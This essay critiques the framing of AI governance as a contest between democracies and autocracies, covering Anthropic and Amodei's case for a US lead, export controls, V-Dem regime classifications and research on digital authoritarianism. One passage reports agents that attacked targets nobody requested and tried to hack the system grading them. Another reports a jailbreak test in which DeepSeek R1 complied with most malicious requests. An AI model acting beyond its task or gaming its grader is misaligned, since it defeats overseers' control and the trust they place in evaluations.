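# Critiques of the democracy-versus-authoritarianism frame in AI governance

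## What the frame claims and where it came from

Many governments, companies and analysts present the governance of artificial intelligence (AI) as a contest between democracies and authoritarian states, above all China. *2028*, a policy paper published on 14 May 2026 by the American AI company Anthropic, states the view in one sentence: "Democracies, not authoritarian regimes, must lead in AI development and deployment." Researchers at the think tank Brookings count the prestige and reach of liberal values among the stakes of the technology competition with China. The view acts as a frame because it defines the parties to the contest as two kinds of state and the prize as a lead in AI. This draws attention away from other ways of sorting the problem, such as by what a government does with AI or by how dangerous a given system is.

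The lead is chiefly in frontier AI, meaning the most capable models at a given time. Fortune (2026) names Anthropic, OpenAI and Google among the "frontier labs" that build them. The main input to these models is compute, the chips and data centres used to train and run them. American companies develop the most capable chips, so Washington can limit other countries' access through export controls, which are legal limits on selling listed goods and technology abroad. Here they apply mainly to advanced chips and the tools for making them. But Anthropic points out that US export law covers the sale of a chip and not its remote use, so a Chinese company can still train a model on restricted chips in a Southeast Asian data centre.

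### Three claims in one

The frame combines a descriptive, a causal and a prescriptive claim, and much of the dispute over it comes from treating the three as one.

The descriptive claim is that democracies and autocracies use AI differently. Anthropic supports it with evidence about China, writing that the Chinese Communist Party already uses AI to censor speech and repress dissidents, and that state security agencies in Xinjiang have combined face recognition, biometric data collection and communications monitoring. Because the claim is a comparison, it also needs evidence about what democratic governments do with the same tools and what would stop them from doing worse.

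The causal claim is that whoever leads in AI will set the rules for everyone else. Anthropic holds that the political systems in which companies build the most advanced AI will shape the norms for developing and deploying it, and its favourable scenario for 2028 describes how this might happen. In that scenario, better models and more compute win customers abroad until much of the world economy runs on American AI. The lead also makes the United States a more attractive partner, so the coalition that writes the norms grows, which enlarges the market further. Washington can then bargain with Beijing from a position of strength.

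The prescriptive claim is that democracies should keep a lead in AI, coordinate with one another and restrict their rivals. Anthropic wants a lead of 12 to 24 months in frontier capabilities. To achieve this, it advocates tighter chip controls, promotion of American AI exports and action against what it calls distillation attacks, in which Chinese labs use fraudulent accounts to collect American models' answers and train their own models on them.

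A reader can accept the descriptive claim, including everything about Xinjiang, and still doubt the causal claim that a country's political habits spread with its technology. A government that buys a foreign model still writes its own law about whom the police may track. Chinese labs often release open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter, and Anthropic itself warns that users can then remove the maker's safeguards. This lends the doubt some support, because if safeguards are so easy to remove, the maker's norms need not spread with the product. The causal claim is stronger for suppliers of chips and closed models, who keep more control over their customers.

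A person can also accept the causal claim without the descriptive one. The US administration states on the website for its *AI Action Plan* that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set the global standards. This claim doesn't depend on how a country chooses its rulers, so a planner in Beijing could agree with it.

The prescription does not follow from the two claims together. Anthropic regards a neck-and-neck race as dangerous because companies under pressure would release models sooner and with less testing, and governments would hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. It concludes that the United States should pull further ahead. Someone with the same fear might prefer an agreement under which both sides slow down. Choosing between these remedies requires further judgements about whether a large lead is attainable, how the rival would respond to the attempt, and whether either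 side would keep an agreement. A government could also accept one part of the prescription and reject another. For example, it could want democracies to agree on common limits for police face recognition but have no wish to restrict China's supply of chips.

### Which states count as democracies

Testing the descriptive claim requires a way to classify states. The most detailed scheme comes from Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a project at the University of Gothenburg that draws on more than 4,200 country experts. *Regimes of the World (RoW)* (Lührmann, Tannenberg and Lindberg, 2018) uses V-Dem data to define four regime types, two democratic and two autocratic. Political scientists usually call an authoritarian state an "autocracy". The examples and counts below come from *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026).

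| Regime type | What marks it | Example | Countries, end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal democracy | Free and fair multiparty elections; courts and a legislature that constrain the executive; civil liberties and equality before the law | Japan | 31 |
| Electoral democracy | Free and fair multiparty elections, with enough freedom of expression and association to make them meaningful | Argentina | 56 |
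| Electoral autocracy | Multiparty elections that fall short on fairness or on those freedoms | India | 57 |
| Closed autocracy | No elections for the chief executive, or none with real competition | China | 35 |

A country counts as a democracy rather than an autocracy if it scores above 2 out of 4 on each of two measures, multiparty elections and free and fair elections, and above 0.5 on an electoral democracy index that runs from 0 to 1. To count as a liberal democracy, it must also score above 0.8 on a separate index of liberal institutions and do well on access to justice and the transparency of law enforcement.

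Liberal democracies differ from electoral ones largely in the strength of their institutional checks: the courts, legislatures, elections, independent regulators and free press that can expose, stop or reverse what a government does. These checks may matter more for AI governance than elections alone. A government that won a fair vote could still use face recognition to track its opponents if no court would hear their complaint and no newspaper dared to print it.

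In a commentary that Nord and colleagues print in the same volume, four of V-Dem's five principal investigators call the cut-offs between classes arbitrary. The underlying scores are continuous, so two countries in neighbouring classes may differ less than two in the same class. Given measurement error, 21 countries are close enough to the main cut-off that they might belong on the other side. Japan and China are still easy to tell apart, but a policy that divides the world into two camps will treat many countries in the middle according to small differences in score, or according to something other than regime type.

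### From techno-democracies to American dominance

The idea that democracies should band together over technology is older than the current generation of AI. By 2020 Britain had called for a "Democracy 10" to deal with issues including 5G mobile networks, and former US officials had proposed a "Tech 10". That October, Cohen and Fontaine (2020) made the case to a wider audience in *Uniting the Techno-Democracies*, published in the journal Foreign Affairs. They argued that the internet had once seemed a threat to dictators everywhere, but that autocracies had since caught up. They wrote that China had overtaken the United States in face recognition, 5G, digital payments and commercial drones, and that leaders in Russia, Iran, Venezuela and elsewhere were following its example. They still saw an American advantage in some fields, including AI. They proposed an alliance of like-minded countries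 to regain influence over how people develop and use new technology.

Fontaine headed the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank that published its blueprint, *Common Code* (2020), in the same month. *Common Code* proposed an alliance of ten countries and the European Union, with no formal treaty and decisions by consensus. Members would align their controls on exports of chipmaking equipment to China and agree on norms for surveillance technology, including what due process people should have. So all three parts of the prescription (keep a lead, coordinate, restrict) were in place two years before ChatGPT's release, in a document that treated AI as one technology among several.

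The political label and V-Dem's categories match only loosely in the membership list. CNAS asked for a commitment to liberal democratic values, but V-Dem now classes three of its ten countries, Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States, as electoral rather than liberal democracies, though near the top of that category. CNAS named India as the logical candidate for expansion, and V-Dem now rates India an electoral autocracy. The alliance also required a large economy and broad technical capability, which excluded most of the world's democracies. An essay in the Council on Foreign Relations' *How Should Democracies Confront China's Digital Rise?* raised the practical difficulty that a club of ten or twelve would leave out "swing states" such as Indonesia, Kenya and Brazil, where China and its competitors were contending for influence.

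President Joe Biden's administration took up the language. In a July 2021 speech reported by the American Institute of Physics, Secretary of State Antony Blinken said, "Democracies have to pass the tech test together." On 9 and 10 December, Biden convened the first Summit for Democracy, where leaders from 100 governments made pledges. According to the White House's *Summit for Democracy Summary of Proceedings* (2021), the United States would spend up to $424 million over the following year across five areas, including technology for democracy, and one panel dealt with "digital authoritarianism".

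The summit's main measure on technology was narrower than the rhetoric around it. The United States, Australia, Denmark and Norway launched an initiative on export controls and human rights, with support from Canada, France, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom. It targeted surveillance and hacking tools that governments use against dissidents, journalists and minorities, and was to begin with a voluntary code of conduct for licensing exports. The White House's *Export Controls and Human Rights Initiative Launched at the Summit for Democracy* (2021) also lists companies that the United States had recently cut off from American technology. Some were Chinese firms involved in the repression in Xinjiang. Two others, NSO Group and Candiru, were Israeli spyware makers, and V-Dem counted Israel as a liberal democracy until 2023. In these cases the United States restricted companies for what they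 had done or enabled, regardless of their home country's regime type. Holding back a rival's entire AI industry is a different policy, although both are called export controls.

Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, published *Who will control the future of AI?* in the Washington Post on 25 July 2024. Altman described two futures. In one, the United States and its allies spread AI's benefits and open up access to it; in the other, authoritarian governments use it to entrench and extend their power. "There is no third option," he wrote. Ma (2024), in the Fortune article *Sam Altman issues call to arms to ensure 'democratic AI'*, reported that Altman asked for stronger security at AI companies, far more data centres and power plants, commercial diplomacy with clear rules on export controls and foreign investment, and new international models for setting norms.

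OpenAI had an obvious interest in the data centres and power plants, which is a reason to check the argument carefully but does not show that it is wrong. The article was also less stark than its best-known line. In discussing norms, Altman called for a continuing dialogue with China and mentioned an AI counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency, the United Nations body that inspects nuclear sites, as one possible model. By February 2026, according to Business Today's *AI for all* (2026), Altman was warning that concentrating advanced AI in a single company or nation would be a long-term risk. That warning is hard to reconcile with a plan that relies on one nation's lead, unless that nation shares its AI.

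The present US administration still describes AI as a contest, but largely as one for American dominance rather than between democracy and authoritarianism. In the foreword to the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), President Donald Trump called it a national security imperative to hold "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, said in the White House (2025) announcement of the plan that America must remain the dominant force in AI and that the world should continue to run on American technology. In May 2026, Trump said in a remark reported by Fortune, "We're leading China, we're leading everybody", a group that includes the allies with whom CNAS and Altman wanted to build a coalition.

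Official language still invokes democracy. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), a June fact sheet on AI in national security, promises to protect civil liberties and traces the military's authority to use AI to voters, through the president they elect. Democracy here means accountability inside the United States, under a programme of American dominance. This version keeps the causal claim and most of the prescription, but they no longer depend on a difference between regime types. Anthropic's May 2026 paper therefore argues for democratic leadership in older terms than the government's, though it praises the government's plan to export American AI.

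Critics object that the frame overstates how differently democracies and autocracies use AI, serves to justify shutting out rivals, and feeds an AI race in which each side speeds up, and may cut precautions, for fear of losing. Defenders reply that institutional checks make the difference real, because judges, legislators, voters and journalists in a democracy can expose and stop abuses of AI, while nobody outside the ruling circle can do so in a closed autocracy.

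## The case for democracies leading in AI

People who want democracies to lead in AI point to courts and elections, but they also argue that AI may soon make possible repression that needs few people to carry it out and military power that other countries cannot match. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has made this argument at greatest length, in a series of essays that began in October 2024. It starts from a forecast that AI will soon be very capable. In a statement on the Paris AI summit of February 2025, Anthropic expected AI to become comparable to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", possibly by 2026 or 2027 and almost certainly by 2030. Less capable AI could still make surveillance cheaper, but it would be much less likely to upset the balance between countries.

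### Repression without enforcers

Amodei (2026) argues in *The Adolescence of Technology* that autocracies today depend on people to carry out their orders, and that there are limits to how inhumane those people will be. A soldier may refuse to fire on a crowd, and a police officer may overlook a neighbour's forbidden books. AI could remove this limit by doing these people's work. Amodei describes a system that reads a whole country's communications and lists everyone who disagrees with the government, including those who have never said so openly. Swarms of armed drones could follow every citizen, and AI agents that get to know people over years could shape their opinions. A ruler with such tools would need only a handful of loyal operators.

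Amodei acknowledges that this could happen in a democracy too. Democracies have safeguards against turning the army and the intelligence services on their own population, but a government that needs very few people to operate its tools might get around them. The argument favours democracies because their institutional checks would remain once the enforcers were gone. In a closed autocracy, the reluctance of soldiers and officials is one of the few limits on the ruler, so losing it would matter more.

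The evidence from China supports part of this. Anthropic writes that AI in Xinjiang has enabled repression on a scale that humans alone could not achieve, and that China's exports of the technology have helped autocrats elsewhere stifle dissent. Shultz (2026), a hostile critic, accepts much of the record on China itself. *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China* cites ample reporting that the Chinese Communist Party uses AI to tighten its grip on expression, and reports that it has given local police "predictive policing" tools. It is harder to establish how much AI adds to older methods of repression. In these examples, AI helps enforcers but does not replace them, since police officers still have to arrest the people that cameras find. The claim that rulers will be able to do without the officers is a forecast, and it depends on drones and robots as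 well as on better models.

The risk of governments using AI to repress their own citizens is a weaker argument for democracies leading than it first appears. A government can watch its citizens with models that are good enough for the job, even if they aren't the best in the world. If China stayed two years behind the United States, it would still have today's American capabilities in two years. Amodei similarly argues that even if several powers had equally strong AI and none could conquer the others, each could repress its own people and be very hard to overthrow.

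His remedies therefore go beyond democracies being first. He would not sell chips, chipmaking tools or data centres to the Chinese Communist Party. He would help democracies' intelligence services weaken autocracies from within, and he wants an international taboo against some uses of AI for mass surveillance and propaganda, strong enough that they are treated as crimes against humanity. Denying chips could delay automated repression in China, perhaps by years, but whether it could prevent that repression depends on how long China remains unable to make enough good chips of its own.

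### The military balance

The main reason for democracies to be ahead in AI, rather than just well equipped, is military. Anthropic reports that China's armed forces already buy commercial AI, including models from the Chinese lab DeepSeek that coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles and support cyberattacks. It expects that a government will be able to deploy a new capability of this kind within weeks. AI could also speed up research on semiconductors, biotechnology and materials, which would turn a lead in AI into a lead in those fields too.

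The most concrete example is Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic released to selected partners in April 2026. It can find weaknesses in software and chain them into an attack without human help. Defenders can use the same ability. With access to the model, Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese lab had built such a model first, Beijing could have used it to penetrate American infrastructure before anyone else had a comparable tool. This scenario is hypothetical, but the capability exists, and for a time only a few organisations had it.

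Amodei's larger claims are forecasts. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), he imagined a country with 100 million AI geniuses that assigns 10 million each to military strategy, drone production and weapons research. He suggested that a country three years behind in AI could be like medieval swordsmen facing US Marines from the Second World War.

Amodei thinks nuclear weapons may no longer deter an attack, because powerful AI might find ways to locate nuclear submarines or disable the satellites that detect launches. He adds that an attacker could rely on surveillance and propaganda, leaving no clear moment to threaten retaliation. He admits that all of this may be infeasible, but thinks the stakes are too high to rely on nuclear deterrence.

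Another objection is that defences will improve along with attacks. Amodei replies that only a country with comparable AI could build them, and that a country that fell behind might not be able to catch up, since each generation of AI helps to design the next. Amodei (2026) gives some evidence of this feedback in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, reporting that AI has advanced drastically faster since the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build its successors. But the leader's advantage may not keep growing, because a follower with similar tools would speed up too and could copy some of what the leader had found.

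### What a lead consists of

In *The Race to What?* (2026), Stefan Bauschard, who writes a newsletter on AI and education, thinks the military argument fails to ask what a country needs to lead in. He points out that a country can lead in the performance of its best model, cyber defence, robotics, manufacturing or everyday use of AI, and that different countries may lead in each. An American company might release the best model in September and a Chinese company a better one in October. Bauschard is concerned with advantages that change what one side can do to the other, such as the ability to attack infrastructure in ways the victim cannot detect, counter or repair. One would then need to know whether the advantage works outside a benchmark, whether a country can use it at scale and how long it will last.

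Anthropic divides the competition over AI into four fronts: the most capable models, adoption at home, distribution abroad, and political resilience during the economic transition. It ranks model capability first, but warns that China could make up for weaker models by putting them to use faster.

In *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, Chhabra (2025), Anthropic's head of national security, told a Senate subcommittee that China had added more than 400 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, over ten times as much as the United States. China's manufacturing and defence industrial base was more than twice as large as America's, and its shipbuilding capacity was more than 200 times as large. Chhabra also said that America's best chips were about four times as capable as China's, and that companies made far more of them, probably around a hundred times as many. According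 to a projection that Anthropic cites, China's Huawei will produce only 4% as much computing power as America's Nvidia in 2026, and 2% in 2027.

On these figures, the United States is better placed to build the best model, and China is better placed to turn a good model into ships and drones. Nobody has shown how many months of advantage in models would offset an advantage in factories. With a lead of 12 to 24 months, the United States would have a capability that much earlier than China, but it is unclear what it could do with it in the meantime. Bauschard calls the claim that a Chinese lead would endanger the world "more asserted than demonstrated". This criticism is fair for military domination but less fair for cyberattacks, where Mythos Preview meets several of Bauschard's own tests.

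### How a lead might reduce racing

Anthropic's fear of a neck-and-neck race also gives it a safety argument for a large lead, which would allow a longer slowdown. In his September essay, Amodei argues that American companies should slow down to make their systems safer, but that any slowdown should be "limited by the lead" they have over authoritarian states (a passage Shultz quotes), because Chinese projects would overtake them if they slowed by more than that.

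*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a passage from Amodei's November essay in which he writes that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Amodei wants more time than that. He believes that an extra year or two of work on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what their developers intend) could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. A lead of 12 to 24 months would provide that time.

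If AI companies slow down for safety, their lead over China shrinks. Using 18 months of a 24-month lead on caution would put them in the close contest that Anthropic wants to avoid, with little of the military advantage that was the other reason for leading. They could keep more of the lead, but would then have less time for safety. This approach works best if China's progress also slows, whether because of chip controls or an agreement.

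A lead over China would also do nothing about competition among American companies, which Amodei says are rarely more than a few months apart. He therefore proposes that companies in democracies agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Some of that coordination would need government support because competitors face legal obstacles to arranging it themselves.

In November, Anthropic announced that it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, so a company can slow down somewhat without a lead of 12 to 24 months. But Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race, which suggests that the companies think they can spare little time.

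The claim that a lead would make safety talks more productive is also a forecast. The reasoning is that a country far behind has more to gain from a deal and less hope of winning without one. But it might also refuse terms that would lock in its inferiority or, as Bauschard warns, attack before the American advantage became permanent. The limited evidence comes from modest steps. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, applauds the White House for establishing a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. The two governments did this while the American lead was much smaller than Anthropic recommends. However, a hotline requires little of each side, and an agreement to limit the most capable systems would be a much harder test.

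### How careful Chinese labs are

Anthropic argues that Chinese developers are less careful than American ones, which adds a safety reason to the political and military ones for wanting American developers to lead. It reports that, as of 2025, only 3 of 13 top Chinese labs had published any safety evaluation results, and none had disclosed evaluations for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks. It also cites a test by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation that used a common jailbreak, a way of wording requests to get around a model's refusals. DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American reference models. An independent assessment published in April 2026 found that Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese lab Moonshot, refused requests related to weapons of mass destruction far less often than leading American models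 did.

The gap in the jailbreak test is too large to be due to chance, but it concerns only one kind of safeguard in one lab's model from May 2025. The count of 3 in 13 covers only what labs publish, and they may run tests they don't publish. Anthropic gives no equivalent count for American companies.

All of these findings concern misuse by people. Amodei also predicts that Chinese projects will run misalignment risks that American companies are "carefully preventing", but the American record on this is poor. His own September essay describes an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the system grading them. He adds that similar but less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. Shultz objects that Amodei offers no evidence that people in China care less about losing control of AI,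 and Anthropic itself reports growing concern among Chinese researchers.

A difference in safety practices between Chinese and American labs does not show that regime type causes it. Anthropic holds that companies cut precautions under competitive pressure, and Chinese labs have been working to catch up with fewer chips and less money, which may partly explain their weaker safeguards. If so, a Chinese lab with a comfortable lead might become more careful, and an American lab that fell behind might become less careful.

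### Amodei's position since 2024

Amodei's advice has moved from scaling up quickly towards slowing down, although his view on chips has hardly changed. In October 2024 he proposed an "entente", a coalition of democracies that would seek a clear advantage in powerful AI, even if only a temporary one. In *The Hopium Wars*, an essay against the strategy, Tegmark (2024) quotes its main elements: securing the supply chain, scaling quickly, and blocking or delaying adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment.

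In January 2026, Amodei added limits on what democracies may do with AI. He ranked democracies that are competitive in AI as the second greatest threat, after the Chinese Communist Party and ahead of non-democratic countries with large data centres and AI companies, including his own. He wrote that democracies should use AI for defence in "all ways except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries". He ruled out mass surveillance and mass propaganda at home. He considered autonomous weapons and AI for strategic decisions harder cases, since democracies may need them to defend themselves, and asked for extreme care and outside oversight. Anthropic has also argued with the Pentagon over some uses of its models.

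Amodei does not think existing American law is enough. He suggests that it would probably be constitutional for the government to record conversations in public places on a huge scale. Until now nobody could have sorted through the recordings, but AI could transcribe them all and estimate the loyalty of most citizens.

By June, the proposed coalition had entry conditions. It would begin with like-minded democracies and later admit "less naturally aligned" countries that were ready to meet its standards. Members would share chips with one another and deny them to adversaries. They would have to reject AI-powered repression and adopt safeguards like those Amodei proposed for the United States, including a ban on fully autonomous weapons at home and an end to government purchases of citizens' data from companies for bulk analysis. In the long run, a country's conduct could therefore matter more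 than its regime type. The United States, the coalition's most powerful member, would also have to make changes, because its law still allowed such purchases when Amodei wrote.

The September essay asked the industry to slow down. Amodei set out three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators continuing access, much like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
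2. Companies in democracies agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones as far as possible, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

This gives authoritarian governments a part in making AI safe, which the 2024 goal of gaining a clear advantage over them did not require. But the terms remain unequal. In the November essay, Amodei describes the third step as seeking coordination with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls". He still maintains that authoritarian states must not build AI first. Beijing would have to accept limits from a government that was restricting its supply of chips. It might agree if it feared losing control of AI more than it resented the restrictions.

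### Support from people who do not sell AI

AI companies have a commercial stake in the policies they urge. Chip controls and measures against distillation hold back competitors, and armed forces that want to stay ahead are customers. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) noted in September that Anthropic was ahead of its rivals and preparing to sell shares to the public. The Decoder reports that critics accuse the company of stoking fears to limit competition, and that others point to its $200 million contract with the Pentagon. But some of what Anthropic does and proposes goes against its commercial interests. Chhabra testified that it refuses to serve companies anywhere in the world that are majority-owned from China, and Amodei wants the government to be able to block dangerous models, including Anthropic's own.

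Concern about a Chinese lead also extends beyond the industry. Amodei cites Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, as sharing the view that such a lead would gravely endanger the United States and the world. Bauschard objects to Amodei's reasoning but accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, and that democracies need enough technological, economic and military strength to deter aggression. This argument supports keeping up in the capabilities that matter for defence, a more modest aim than a two-year lead in everything.

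The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gives a lead a smaller role in its strategy. Writing for the group in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) argues that making the risks of superintelligence very small would take many years of slower progress. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so the United States probably cannot gain enough time by itself. Lifland would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and try very hard to negotiate a slowdown with Beijing. American companies would resume only if negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race regardless. They would then go as slowly as they could without losing to China, while the United States looked for ways to slow China down.

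## The case that the difference is overstated

Advocates of a democratic lead assume that a state's regime type is a good guide to how it will use powerful AI. Many critics doubt this, usually without denying what China has done in Xinjiang. They argue that the labels "democracy" and "autocracy" are too crude to predict how a particular police force, intelligence agency or company will behave, and that people who rely on them will overlook abuses at home.

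### Judging practices instead of regimes

The theory behind this objection is older than the current generation of AI. Glasius (2018), in *What authoritarianism is … and is not*, points out that political scientists usually call a state authoritarian if it does not hold free and fair elections. This test covers how rulers gain power, not what they do with it. From 2002 to 2008, the CIA ran a secret detention and interrogation programme in several countries, which the US administration hid even from members of the congressional intelligence committees. It would be strange to call the United States an authoritarian regime because of this programme, but Glasius thinks it would also be a mistake to rule out the word "authoritarian" just because Americans had elected their president.

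She therefore applies the word to practices. She takes accountability to mean that people in power must explain their conduct to others who can question and judge it, and that they may face consequences. An authoritarian practice is a pattern of organised action that sabotages a political actor's accountability to the people it controls or to their representatives. The actor may deny them information through secrecy or disinformation, or disable their voice, for example by censoring or intimidating critics. The actor could be a whole government, a single agency, or a partnership between states and companies.

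The definition excludes isolated lies and secrecy under public rules, such as confidential briefings to a parliamentary committee. It also excludes bodies that merely lack accountability, perhaps because nobody ever set up a way to question them. Glasius keeps a separate category of illiberal practices, which infringe a person's autonomy and dignity. It includes torture and invasion of privacy, whether or not the government hides them.

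In *Illiberal and Authoritarian Practices in the Digital Sphere*, Glasius and Michaelsen (2018) apply the two concepts in the title to the US National Security Agency (NSA), whose worldwide data collection Edward Snowden revealed in 2013. They argue that eavesdropping on private communications is legitimate only if it targets a named person under a warrant with a stated purpose and time limit. Mass collection cannot meet that standard, so they call it illiberal, and they call the sustained secrecy around it authoritarian. By the same reasoning, a police force may be acting illiberally but not in an authoritarian way if it scans every face in a square under a published law and answers questions about the scanning. If it instead misleads parliament about the scanning for years, its conduct is both illiberal and authoritarian.

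The NSA case is good evidence that elections alone do not determine how an agency uses its tools. Neither George W. Bush nor Barack Obama appears to have explicitly ordered the agency's mass data collection. It grew out of a shared understanding among intelligence officials of what national security allowed, and it continued after the presidency changed parties.

However, the argument does not show that authoritarian practices are equally common everywhere. Glasius allows that they may be more endemic to some governments' way of ruling than to others', and she and Michaelsen don't consider research on regime types obsolete. Counting the practices might show that regime type predicts them rather well.

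The result would also depend on how they defined the practices. *Digital authoritarianism* (2024), a review of the literature, found that much of it uses this and related terms without a clear definition, which makes comparison difficult. Pearson (2024), in *Defining Digital Authoritarianism*, proposes a very broad definition, under which a technology can promote authoritarianism even if nobody intends to repress anyone. A critic using it need not prove what a government intended. But Pearson's examples include loneliness caused by technology, and a definition that covers loneliness would apply to every rich country, so it would be of little use for comparing democracies with autocracies.

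### Power in private hands

Critics also point out that companies in democracies hold powers over surveillance and speech that voters barely control. Neff (2025), in *Can Democracy Survive AI?*, notes that two American companies control 55% of the world's cloud computing capacity, on which most AI depends. Neff argues that such companies shape public investment and infrastructure without answering to the public. The Biden administration published principles for safe and fair AI, but Neff observes that it set no binding rules.

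Private and state power can also reinforce each other. *Through a glass, darkly* (Hintz and Milan, 2018) describes data-based surveillance in Western democracies as a product of collaboration between states and industry, removed from the usual mechanisms of accountability. Companies gave the NSA data, sometimes voluntarily and sometimes under duress. A government that can obtain the records companies already keep has less need to build its own surveillance system.

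By Glasius's standard, though, much of this is a lack of accountability rather than sabotage of it. A legislature that has not regulated cloud companies could still do so. Independent companies can also resist the state, as Anthropic did in its dispute with the Pentagon. Chinese companies have much less room to do this. In 2020 the authorities suspended the share sale of Ant Group, the financial company linked to Alibaba, and its founder Jack Ma largely disappeared from public view for five years. Private power is therefore a gap in democratic control, but it can also limit the state.

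### Mixed cases and changing governments

Many countries fit neither camp well. V-Dem classes India, Hungary and Singapore as electoral autocracies, although all three hold multiparty elections. It puts the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Qatar in the same class as China, yet these Gulf monarchies partner with American technology companies. If regime type mattered most, these partnerships would be about as objectionable as partnerships with Chinese firms. Supporters of the Gulf partnerships need another argument, such as that the Gulf states are friendly or too small to threaten the United States.

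Even specialists disagree about how to classify individual countries. Glasius cites Venezuela under Hugo Chávez, who won repeated elections while his government harassed opponents and journalists. One team of political scientists classed it as a democracy in data running to 2009, while another classed it as a dictatorship from 2006. Looking at practices avoids the dispute, since one can say both that voters chose Chávez and that his government silenced critics.

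Politicians may also keep calling a country a democracy for decades, whatever its current government does. V-Dem's score for liberal democracy in the United States, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.75 to 0.57 in 2025, the largest annual decline in the country's history. Four of the project's principal investigators, in a commentary published by Nord and colleagues, attribute this mostly to reduced media freedom and Congress's failure to hold the executive accountable. Media freedom and congressional oversight are among the institutional checks that defenders of the frame rely on.

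The electoral measures held steady. In a V-Dem Institute press release, the political scientist Staffan Lindberg called the 2026 midterm elections a critical test and warned that the country's score would fall further if election quality also declined.

Hungary has moved in the other direction. Voters removed Viktor Orbán's government in April 2026 (Lavers 2026, *New Hungarian government to scrap anti-LGBTQ adoption law*), a few months after V-Dem had classed the country as an autocracy. This suggests that some checks can survive well below the threshold for democracy. But the laws changed more slowly than the government. In September, Human Rights Watch's *Reforms to Hungary's Anti-LGBT Laws Welcome, but More to Do* (2026) credited the new leaders with an important step towards ending the legal targeting of LGBT people, but said the work was unfinished. A new government could likewise inherit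 surveillance powers and databases.

Such swings are unusual. In 2025 V-Dem's liberal democracy score changed by a statistically significant amount in only 4 of 179 countries. V-Dem updates its ratings every year, so the objection applies more to people who use old labels than to the classification. The objection matters most for decisions with lasting effects, such as where to build data centres or which police forces to equip, because the government that later controls them may be very different from the one that signed the contract.

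### A difference of degree

*Digital Authoritarianism Without Authoritarians?*, Kopania's paper for the European Consortium for Political Research, compares how the United States and China govern face recognition, using policy documents, privacy assessments, public debate and technical standards. American federal agencies adopted the technology quickly and routinely ran searches without training requirements or safeguards for civil liberties. From 2023 they issued guidelines that refer to ethics and public trust but often lack enforceable limits or independent oversight. Kopania calls this "symbolic self-regulation" because it makes the agencies look restrained while leaving them free to decide for themselves.

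China's system is more centralised and more openly political. Officials present face recognition in the Skynet and Sharp Eyes programmes as a tool for social stability, and justify it in terms of security, harmony and modernisation. Kopania concludes that these justifications differ from those in democracies "less in kind than in degree".

This conclusion is about how governments justify and regulate face recognition, and governments that give similar justifications can act very differently. Two governments may both cite security, and even buy the same cameras, while one looks for car thieves and the other for people who attend a banned church. A difference of degree can also be enormous, as it is between a country that jails ten journalists and one that jails a thousand.

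Kopania's American evidence also partly supports the other side, because it comes from critical reports by the Government Accountability Office and the Commission on Civil Rights, two public bodies that investigated federal agencies and published their findings. Such reports are an institutional check, though a weak one if the agencies responded only with unenforceable guidelines.

*Shooting the Suns* (Bequelin, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion through Chinese history. Bequelin, a China specialist at Yale Law School and formerly of Amnesty International, traces two old aims in China's approach to AI. One is to save the nation through technology. After foreign powers defeated China in the nineteenth century, the reformer Kang Youwei argued that Europe's strength came from its material power, not its philosophy. Deng Xiaoping took much the same view when he put science at the centre of his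 reforms after 1978. The 1991 war against Iraq added urgency by showing Chinese leaders how far their own forces lagged behind America's.

The other aim is to monitor society to prevent disorder. Imperial governments organised households into units for taxation and control, and the Communist Party built on this with residents' committees and personal files. The Party's leaders learned from the protests of 1989 and the collapse of the Soviet Union to detect grievances before they became political. Cameras, internet censorship and data analysis then gave the Party a far more detailed view of society than any committee could. AI could now extend this system, most of which predates it.

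None of this excuses the system, and Bequelin does not claim that it does. He calls the Party's surveillance capacity unmatched and describes Xinjiang as the place where its dangers are most fully realised. He agrees with Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, that AI built in authoritarian countries will be bound up with authoritarianism. But he rejects the comforting assumption that AI built elsewhere will be free of it. He cites face-recognition searches by American police, the Department of Government Efficiency's mining of federal databases, and official requests for the details of people who criticised immigration enforcement online. He concludes that the difference between China and the United States is increasingly "one of proportion rather than kind".

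The American examples show that AI built in a democracy can serve authoritarian ends. But the wider conclusion is hard to reconcile with Bequelin's own account of China. He finds that almost no force in Chinese society can counterbalance the state, and that the constitution forbids any challenge to the Party's leadership. An American who objects to a database search can join an opposition party, sue or write to a newspaper. These remedies may fail, but having them seems to make the two systems different in kind.

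### Adoption, abuse and correction

The claim that there is "no real difference" between democracies and autocracies can mean that they adopt the same tools, abuse them equally, or are equally able to correct abuse. Each could be true without the others, and each needs different evidence.

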